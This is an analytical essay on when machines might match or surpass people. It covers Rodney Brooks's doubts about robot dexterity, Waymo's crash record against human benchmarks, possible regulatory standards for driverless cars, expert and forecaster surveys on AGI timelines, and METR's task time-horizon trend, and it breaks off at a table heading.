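Tesla and Figure, which both build humanoid robots, plan to train them on video of people using their hands. They hope that enough data will do for dexterity what it did for speech recognition, image labelling and language. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks replies that each of those successes relied on careful preparation of the data. Speech systems use sound processing that grew out of telephone engineering. Image systems keep neighbouring points of a picture together, preserving the order that LeCun's imaginary surgeon would destroy. Language models learn from writing, which people invented to store speech. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch and play it back.

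A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long.

But she does light the match, even though she has had no time to get used to numb fingers. A robot that never had a sense of touch could practise without one for years. A reader of the essay mentioned a woman born without touch who holds down a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing. His example of reaching into a bag and finding an object by feel is convincing, because no camera can see inside. His case is weaker for jobs in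 plain view, because the people who steered robots for Nguyen and colleagues could feel little or nothing through them and still produced good demonstrations.

Brooks also objects that walking humanoids are unsafe. Most keep their balance by pumping energy into stiff legs, which can hit somebody hard when the robot falls. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much, so its legs carry eight times the energy at the same speed. A fall releases about 16 times the energy, because the body also drops twice as far. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot, which would rule it out as a carer.

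He has made dated predictions since 2018. The main ones still open that concern robots and driving come from the *Scorecard* and from Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, an update from mid-2026:

| What would happen | Brooks's date |
|---|---|
| Driverless taxis operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 at the earliest |
| A robot helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 at the earliest |
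| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 |
| An affordable robot can get around almost any American home | 2035 at the earliest |
| Deployed robot hands are no longer "pathetic" beside human ones | After 2036 |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 at the earliest |

Most of these predictions say that something will happen by some year "at the earliest", so every delay confirms them. Brooks has already marked the first two as correct. He also judges strictly. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers freely choose their destination before 2032. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, appears to offer such a service now, but Brooks says it doesn't deliver what companies promised because people still help the cars remotely.

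If Brooks is right about hands, machines will not outperform nurses or plumbers by 2036. That would refute the ten-year prediction only if manual skill counts as intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills from their definition of AGI, so a system could meet it without being able to tie a shoelace.

### Winfield's argument and the case for language-model methods

In *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (Robohub, 2014), Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, rejected the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast for 2029. He argued that human intelligence has several kinds, including social and emotional intelligence, and depends on having a body. Engineers would have to design a robot's body and mind together, and they did not know how. A robot as clever as an adult might also need years of something like childhood. Faster computers would not be enough,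 just as a heap of marble doesn't make a cathedral without a design. No machine could apply what it had learned to a completely different problem. Winfield concluded that engineers needed whole new theories and would not have them within 15 years.

With three years to go, Winfield's forecast looks likely to hold for robots, but some of his reasons seem weaker now. Language models learned to discuss law, cookery and programming without a body, a childhood or a new theory of intelligence. Their designers supplied a general method and a lot of text, and training produced most of the internal structure, so in Winfield's terms, much of the design came out of the marble. His point about the body has held up better, since these models are still unreliable when they have to move things.

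Some researchers expect the methods behind language models to work for robots too. In *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), Physical Intelligence presents a newer robot model and claims it shows signs of being able to combine familiar skills in new ways. The company acknowledges that earlier models often struggled even with instructions they had trained on.

The company's main change is how it labels its training data. Robots make many clumsy or failed attempts, and a model trained on good and bad attempts alike tends to imitate the average. The researchers therefore label each attempt with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, they ask it for a fast, high-quality attempt without mistakes. A second model can also generate a picture of what the scene should look like a moment later, such as with the fridge door open. This lets the robot learn from failures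 and from videos of people without copying the failures.

Ai and colleagues report that *π0.7* could operate an espresso machine and follow instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen. It also folded a T-shirt using a robot it had not been trained to do laundry with, and did as well as expert operators steering that robot for the first time. This is a low human standard, because folding a shirt through an unfamiliar robot is much harder than folding it by hand. The company also ran these evaluations itself.

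General AI agents matched specialised robot models in the *RoboColosseum* trials, which is the best independent support for this view. The result suggests that part of what robots lack is the ability to understand instructions and plan, which language models can supply. But those agents were also unreliable, and a robot loses time when it stops to consult one. Some of a robot's mistakes, such as breaking a glass, also can't be corrected the way a chatbot's bad sentence can. Brooks himself accepts that robots' dexterity may improve markedly within ten years while staying far below that of people.

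### Waymo's crash record

Moravec describes Navlab V, an experimental car that crossed the United States in October 1995 and drove itself more than 95% of the time. Handling the rest took decades. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues report in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* that Waymo's taxis had covered 7.14 million miles without a driver in the car by October 2023. A robot arm that succeeds in 19 of 20 trials may be at a similar stage to Navlab V, though today's robot makers have far more money and computing power.

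The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. In that comparison, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Human Progress reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists.

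Waymo has since published its own figures for 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They count crashes whoever was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

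The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars had 88 such crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 169. In some of these, another driver probably hit the Waymo from behind, which its software can do little to prevent.

Waymo has a stake in these results, but it bases them on legally required crash reports and publishes the data for others to check. The human figures are less certain. Police records miss about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo also adjusts the human rates to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it leaves out freeways.

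The published percentages imply that Waymo's cars had only about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, when human drivers would have had 58. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles are too few for a reliable comparison of deaths alone. Small numbers can mislead. The early study found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, which looks better than today's 0.67 but represents just three crashes.

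The cars that set this record also had human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks adds that Waymo pays gig workers for tasks such as closing doors that passengers leave open. According to his later update, the company took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Machines with some human support, then, already have lower crash rates than the average driver on ordinary streets in five mostly warm cities, but nobody has shown the same for snow or mountain roads.

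### Three standards for automated driving

Regulators could require an automated car to drive as a human does, to crash less often than human drivers, or to meet a safety target that makes no reference to humans.

Driving like a human has some value, since cyclists and pedestrians rely on knowing what a car will do next. During the power cut, most people would have treated the dark traffic lights as stop signs and driven on. But people also speed and look at their phones, so similarity to human driving is a poor test of safety. A regulator who applied that test literally would approve a car that copied those habits and reject one that never hit anybody but braked in ways no person would.

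The second standard compares crashes and ignores how the car drives. Anyone using it must decide which human drivers to compare the car with. Waymo uses the average driver, which includes people who are drunk or half asleep. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher bar, requiring ministers to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. British courts already use much the same test to decide whether a person's driving was careless or dangerous.

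Nobody publishes crash rates for careful and competent drivers, so regulators would have to estimate them or judge individual manoeuvres as a court does. Waymo would probably meet the standard on the roads it uses now. To match its record, careful drivers would need to have fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver and about a twentieth as many serious crashes (perhaps a seventh, if Waymo has been lucky so far).

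A fixed limit would avoid the question of which humans to compare cars with, but it could give odd results. Suppose regulators allowed 0.2 serious crashes per million miles everywhere. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 0.10 in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. A car with a rate of 0.15 would be legal in both cities, although it would make Phoenix more dangerous. If regulators set the limit at 0.005 instead, they would ban Waymo's present cars while still allowing human drivers, who have about 20 times as many serious crashes.

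| Standard | Could permit | Could forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Drives as a human does | A car that speeds along with the traffic | A much safer car that behaves strangely |
| Crashes less than the average driver | A car that is worse than a sober, attentive person | A car that is exactly as safe as the average driver |
| At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | A car that rarely hurts anyone but blocks junctions, if regulators count only crashes | A car that would prevent some crashes but falls short of a good driver |
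| Fixed limit on serious crashes | A car that is worse than local drivers on quiet roads | A car that is safer than local drivers on difficult roads |

A regulator could set some fixed rules without crash statistics. For example, it could require a car always to drive slowly enough to stop within the range of its sensors. An engineer can check compliance by testing the brakes and sensors, without knowing how people drive. The rule would not cover every danger, and somebody would still have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

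## Expert forecasts and their past record

Musk and Hassabis expect machines to overtake or match people well within ten years. Larger groups of researchers and forecasters mostly give later dates, although these dates have moved much closer since 2022. Forecasts like these have a poor record. Scientists have been giving dates for human-level machines since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed.

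### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It asks people who have recently published at leading AI conferences when machines will reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) define this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They tell respondents to ignore any advantage that comes only from being human, as in jury service, and to say when machines could do the work, even if nobody uses them.

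Each respondent gives three pairs of dates and probabilities, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The researchers fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves. The survey's main result is the year in which the average reaches 50%. In a separate question, respondents give the same kind of estimates for the automation of all occupations.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of automating all occupations |
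|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The sample sizes are from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the 2024 dates are from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 survey until September 2026, so its newest figures predate anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

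Experts' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. It moved 13 years earlier over the next year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024.

These dates are all more than ten years away, but an even chance by 2042 still leaves a considerable chance by 2036. In the 2023 survey, the average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, and a straight line between those points gives 28% in 2036. For the 2024 survey, 2036 is two-thirds of the way from the survey to the even-chance date. If that survey's curve had the same shape as the 2023 curve, scaled to the earlier even-chance date, a rough estimate of the chance of HLMI by 2036 would be about a third.

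In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent also gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 60% chance within 30 years. Respondents therefore think machines could become slightly better than people at everything and still take decades to become vastly better. Based on those answers, the chance that machines will far exceed people in every profession by 2036 is well below a third.

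### How the definition moves the date

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date was 69 years later when the question was about occupations rather than tasks. This is odd because a job consists of tasks. A surgeon, for example, reads scans, cuts, stitches and talks to families, and if machines could do all of these tasks better and more cheaply, they could presumably do the job. The date for occupations should therefore be close to the date for tasks, or earlier.

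Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but they mention some differences between the questions. Before asking about all occupations, they asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had people name a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest case will probably give a later date. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

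For a third estimate, the researchers asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they started working in it. At the same rate, a field that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another 20. The median result was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for all occupations. The date for occupations therefore looks like the outlier, though the other two estimates could share the same mistake.

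Experts' estimate of the chance that all occupations will be automated by the mid-2030s has hardly changed, although the date by which they see a 50% chance has moved a lot. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey, put the date for a 10% chance at 2036, 20 years after the survey. The 2023 survey put it at 2037.

Some forecasts may be so distant partly because they require machines to do "all" human tasks. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks machines could feasibly do. The median answer was 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents saw a 50% chance that the share would reach 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50. On those figures, going from 90% to 99% would take another 25 years, so a definition that requires every task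 would be met much later than one that requires most.

Under looser definitions, AI may already have reached human-level intelligence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it learned from. Just over 22% said AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Only 6% thought superintelligence existed, which the poll defined as being considerably better than the best human experts in many intellectual fields. A further 21% expected it in six to ten years. The sample is small, and more than half of the respondents thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so the early dates do not reflect only confidence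 in present methods.

### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026. It also compares the forecasts of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both that year and the year before.

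The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. It then asked in which year this would happen, assuming it did.

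The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it came, a median year of 2050. Readers could easily take this for a 50% chance by 2050, but the second answer covers only the futures in which AGI arrives this century. The two have to be multiplied:

$$P(\text{by 2050}) = P(\text{before 2100}) \times P(\text{by 2050, if before 2100}) = 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$$

The experts also gave a conditional chance of 25% by 2039, which becomes 20% when multiplied by 0.8. The chance by 2036 must be lower, at about 15% if it grows evenly from zero in 2026. The chance of AGI also passes 50% later than 2050. The conditional chance must first reach 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 is 0.5, and by the panel's figures that happens in about 2057.

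Multiplying medians like this gives only an approximate result. Suppose three experts give chances of 100%, 80% and 20% that AGI will come this century, and chances of 30%, 50% and 90% that, if it does, it will come by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two figures gives 30%, 40% and 18%, with a median of 30%. The error disappears if the experts who think AGI more likely also expect it sooner, which seems more natural.

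Superforecasters, who have the best general forecasting record, also gave 80%, but their conditional median of 2047 was slightly earlier than the specialists'.

The panel's dates are hard to reconcile with those of AI Impacts. HLMI covers every task, including plumbing and surgery, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The institute's AGI excludes physical work, and the machine can fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost five times as much as a person. This AGI is easier to achieve in most respects, although the machine has to outperform a more capable human. The panel also answered 16 months later, after a period of rapid progress, yet its date was about 15 years further off. The difference must come largely from who answered and how the question was put. For instance, panel members had to predict when most of their colleagues would agree that AGI existed, and people may resist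 that conclusion for years.

The institute also asked how large an effect AI would have by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to agriculture or to the rise of humans, the top two levels of the scale. That is higher than the chance they gave for AGI by then, so some of them apparently expect an effect that large without machines that meet the definition of AGI.

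### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and change it as news arrives. In July 2026, its median date for a "weakly general" AI was August 2028, and its median for the first general AI system was October 2032, with more than 1,800 forecasters on each question. The later date implies a better than even chance of a general system by 2036, but the tests for it are specific and fairly modest, and a machine could pass them all and still be worse at accountancy than an average accountant. The tests include passing as human in a long conversation, assembling a model car from instructions, and doing well on academic and programming questions.

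The AI Futures Project gives much earlier dates for a much harder target. It is a small group of forecasters best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become superintelligent. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks, and so to automate all office work, would arrive before 2028.

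Their main new evidence was a report from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, and guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They then extrapolated several trends, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their computer model that matched METR's estimate, the median arrival date was February 2027.

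The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them extend the same recent acceleration. If the recent figures are too high, the methods will all be wrong in the same direction. METR said it would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence from the report as proprietary. Outsiders therefore can't check the number that changed the forecast most.

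The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also takes the prospect of superintelligence in 2027 seriously, but he thinks the group's forecast goes too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He points out that when growth feeds on itself, a small error in estimating the rate of acceleration can greatly shift the predicted date.

Here is what the various forecasts imply for 2036:

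| Forecasters | What machines must do | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | Just under 10% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Beat strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | About 15% (estimate) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | About a third (estimate) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass a fixed set of tests | More than 50% |
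| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | At least 35–65%, the range for before 2028, without a slowdown |

### Forecasts that came too early

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He and his colleague Allen Newell also expected a computer to discover an important mathematical theorem and to write music that critics would admire. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years, but in 1985 they still could not reliably recognise a spoken sentence.

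Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, so it is safer to judge him by the 1967 prediction. That prediction also failed, on any ordinary reading of "a generation".

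Governments have made the same mistake with large budgets. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge, converse and translate. Its engineers built fast parallel machines for logical inference, but the machines did not hold conversations, and companies found that ordinary computers, which grew cheaper and faster every year, served them better. The planners had relied on one method, hand-written rules of logic, while the systems that eventually conversed learned from text.

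In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and the predictions current in 2012 were similar to earlier ones that had already failed. A date about twenty years ahead is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to interest people but far enough away that few will remember the prediction.

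Armstrong and Sotala's study shows that experts' predictions resembled other people's, which is a good reason to doubt that the experts relied on special knowledge. Most of the predicted dates had not yet come, so nobody could score those predictions for accuracy. Critics sometimes overstate the finding. In BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, Émile Torres cites 2012 research, probably this study, as evidence that experts had been no more accurate than the public.

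The recent surveys only partly fit the old pattern of placing human-level AI about twenty years away. Between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier, whereas a date that was always twenty years away would have moved eight years later. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, with eight years of the drop due to the passage of time and the rest to changes of mind. But 18 years is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found most common in past predictions.

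### Forecasts that came too late

In the first AI Impacts survey, respondents expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, drive a truck by 2027 and work as a surgeon by 2053. Chatbots were writing good school essays by 2023. The ten-year forecast for essays was therefore fairly close, but about three years too late.

Later surveys do not clearly support the common claim that experts consistently underestimate the pace of AI progress. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks from the 2016 survey with their later results, and the expected dates had moved later for 15 tasks and earlier for three. The dates for truck driving, shop work and surgery also moved later, while the date for the job of an AI researcher moved earlier. This is consistent with slow progress in robotics and fast progress in language models.

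However, part of this delay comes from the survey's method. The researchers kept every old task, whether or not they thought machines could already do it, and fitted curves that begin on the day of the survey. A task that machines could already do in 2020 would still have received a date after October 2023. The later dates are therefore poor evidence that the 2016 respondents were too optimistic.

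Benchmark forecasts give clearer results because they can be scored. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. In less than three weeks, the published record had risen by over four-fifths of the increase that experts expected by the end of the year.

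Even forecasters with very short timelines have been surprised by the pace of progress. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its forecast dates had become only slightly earlier and that better modelling had made it somewhat more confident. METR's estimate came less than three months later and implied progress so fast that even the group's most aggressive forecast had given it less than a 4% chance of happening by November. If METR is right, the model was badly wrong about the near future, which makes it a weak basis for naming a month in 2027. Lifland and colleagues say they have reached no strong conclusions about what went wrong.

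Forecasters can underestimate progress on benchmarks without underestimating how soon machines will surpass people. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group predicted 2025 slightly more accurately, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI explains that such a test can't settle the argument because Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has publicly argued that AGI is decades away, disagree more about what rising scores will lead to than about how fast they will rise. Lifland expects systems with better scores to speed up AI research, which then produces still better systems. Someone who expects that step to be slow can predict every benchmark correctly and still put AGI in the 2050s.

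### Who answers, and how the question is put

The forecasts in an expert survey depend partly on which experts reply. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's well-known survey of 2012 and 2013 drew 170 replies. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of these came from the hundred most-cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and they were also the most willing to reply. People who think such AI is centuries away rarely attend these conferences. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found the same effect when they compared conferences. Attendees of a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than attendees of the others, and were more confident in them.

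AI Impacts avoids this by inviting everyone who published at the chosen conferences, and Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it. In the 2023 survey, she and her colleagues found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, but within each group, those who find the subject exciting or frightening may still have been more likely to answer. Only 10% of the people invited to the 2024 survey replied, compared with 21% in 2016. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

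The 2024 sample may also lean the other way, toward later dates. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its names. These employees give earlier dates, perhaps because they have seen models that outsiders haven't, but many also hold shares that would gain value if people believed AGI was close. An outsider can't tell how much each of these affects their forecasts.

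University researchers have similar but weaker incentives, since excitement about AI also brings them grants and students. The AI Futures Project has no product to sell, but it wants companies to pause or slow down, and an early date makes that case more urgent. These incentives don't show that anyone is insincere. Mother Jones describes the people most worried about AI as a small world where many know each other, so a dozen alarmed forecasts from that group may reflect only two or three independent judgments.

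Forecasts vary with researchers' backgrounds, even within the same field. In all three AI Impacts surveys from 2016 to 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) significantly sooner than those who took it in North America.

How the question is asked matters at least as much. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year in which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half for the chance that it would be feasible in 10, 20 or 50 years. The first group's answers put the 50% date 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Respondents were assigned at random, so the wording alone doubled the forecast wait. The headline date of 2047 combines a forecast of roughly 2040 from one group with roughly 2057 from the other.

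Question wording affects the answers, so a small difference between surveys, such as 2042 in one and 2050 in another, may come entirely from the wording. But AI Impacts used the same wordings in 2022 and 2023, and the forecast date still moved 13 years earlier. Even the more cautious version in 2023 gave an earlier date than the two versions combined had given in 2022, so people had changed their minds.

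A median also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. In a 2025 survey described in the 2026 review, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance and another quarter gave it only 30%. If experts knew the answer, their views would be much closer together.

### How much a failed record should count

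Sixty years of wrong dates for human-level AI do not show whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2130, because the dates that have passed would be wrong in either case. Predictions of powered flight had also failed up to 1900, yet the people who said then that someone would soon fly a powered aeroplane were right.

The wait so far does carry some information, and a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives an idea of how much. Suppose nothing is known about an event except that it has failed to happen in $n$ successive years. If every possible yearly chance was equally plausible at the outset, the chance that it happens within the next $k$ years is

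$$P = 1 - \frac{n+1}{n+k+1}$$

AI research began as a field in 1956, and in the 70 years since, no machine has surpassed people in general. Using only that record and ignoring language models, the formula gives a probability of 1 − 71/81, or about 12%, that one will do so in the next ten years. The experts on the institute's panel gave a similar estimate of 15%.

But years may be the wrong unit to count, because far more people work on AI now than in 1970, with vastly more computing power. If each unit of research counts as one attempt, and the next ten years bring as much research as the previous 70 combined, the same formula gives about 50%. Choosing between years and research requires a view about what drives progress, which can't be derived from the failed predictions.

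Past forecasts show that confidence has been a poor guide to accuracy. Simon and Minsky knew as much about computers as anyone alive, yet they underestimated how much was missing. Simon saw chess programs improving but did not foresee how hard it would be to get a machine to follow a conversation. Present forecasters may be overlooking something similar, perhaps the difficulty of building robot hands or of getting machines to learn on the job. The panel's forecasts for 2026 suggest that experts can also be too cautious, so the range of predicted dates should be wider in both directions, and forecasts that name a single year deserve the most doubt.

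Forecasters deserve more trust when they say what would prove them wrong and it can be checked soon. The twenty-year predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied could not be checked soon. Lifland and colleagues' forecast can be checked in January 2028, by whether companies have AI researchers that they prefer to the best humans. If companies don't, and nobody has deliberately slowed the work, that will count heavily against extrapolating from a few months of acceleration. It would be much weaker evidence about 2036, which would still be eight years away.

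## Capability trends and what they imply for ten years

Lifland and colleagues based their dates on measured trends in what machines can do, which outsiders can examine more easily than the reasoning behind a survey answer. Forecasters most often extend the trend in METR's time horizon, which rose from about half a minute for the model behind the first ChatGPT to at least 16 hours for a model METR added in May 2026.

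### How METR measures a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task after asking them to finish as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates.

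An AI agent, meaning a model with tools and software that lets it work in many steps, then attempts each task six times, and METR marks the results automatically. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. One way to write it is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a human, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the agent succeeds half the time, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

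A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simple explanation for why agents succeed less often on longer tasks, which is that they have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. If it were the whole explanation, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.5 it is less than a tenth. The model must therefore also be bad at some kinds of short task and good at some kinds of long one.

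A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so the horizon doesn't imply an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The series and its doubling times

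Most of these figures come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (added by METR) | At least 16 hours |

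*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The new doubling times were 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Changing the tasks shortened the estimate for the period since 2023 by a fifth, from 165 days. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, which is a reason to treat the 89-day figure with some caution.

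The horizons of later models are less well supported than these. In METR's next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) concluded that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has estimated that the best available models can do tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. He converted scores on a different index to get this figure, and nobody has timed people on enough tasks of that length to check it.

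### The extrapolation to a working year

A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year. To get from 16 hours to 2,000, the horizon has to grow 125-fold, which is about seven doublings. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours, and from there a working year is about 9.3 doublings away. Counting from May 2026 gives these dates:

| Doubling time | Working year at 50% success | Working year at 80% success |
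|---|---|---|
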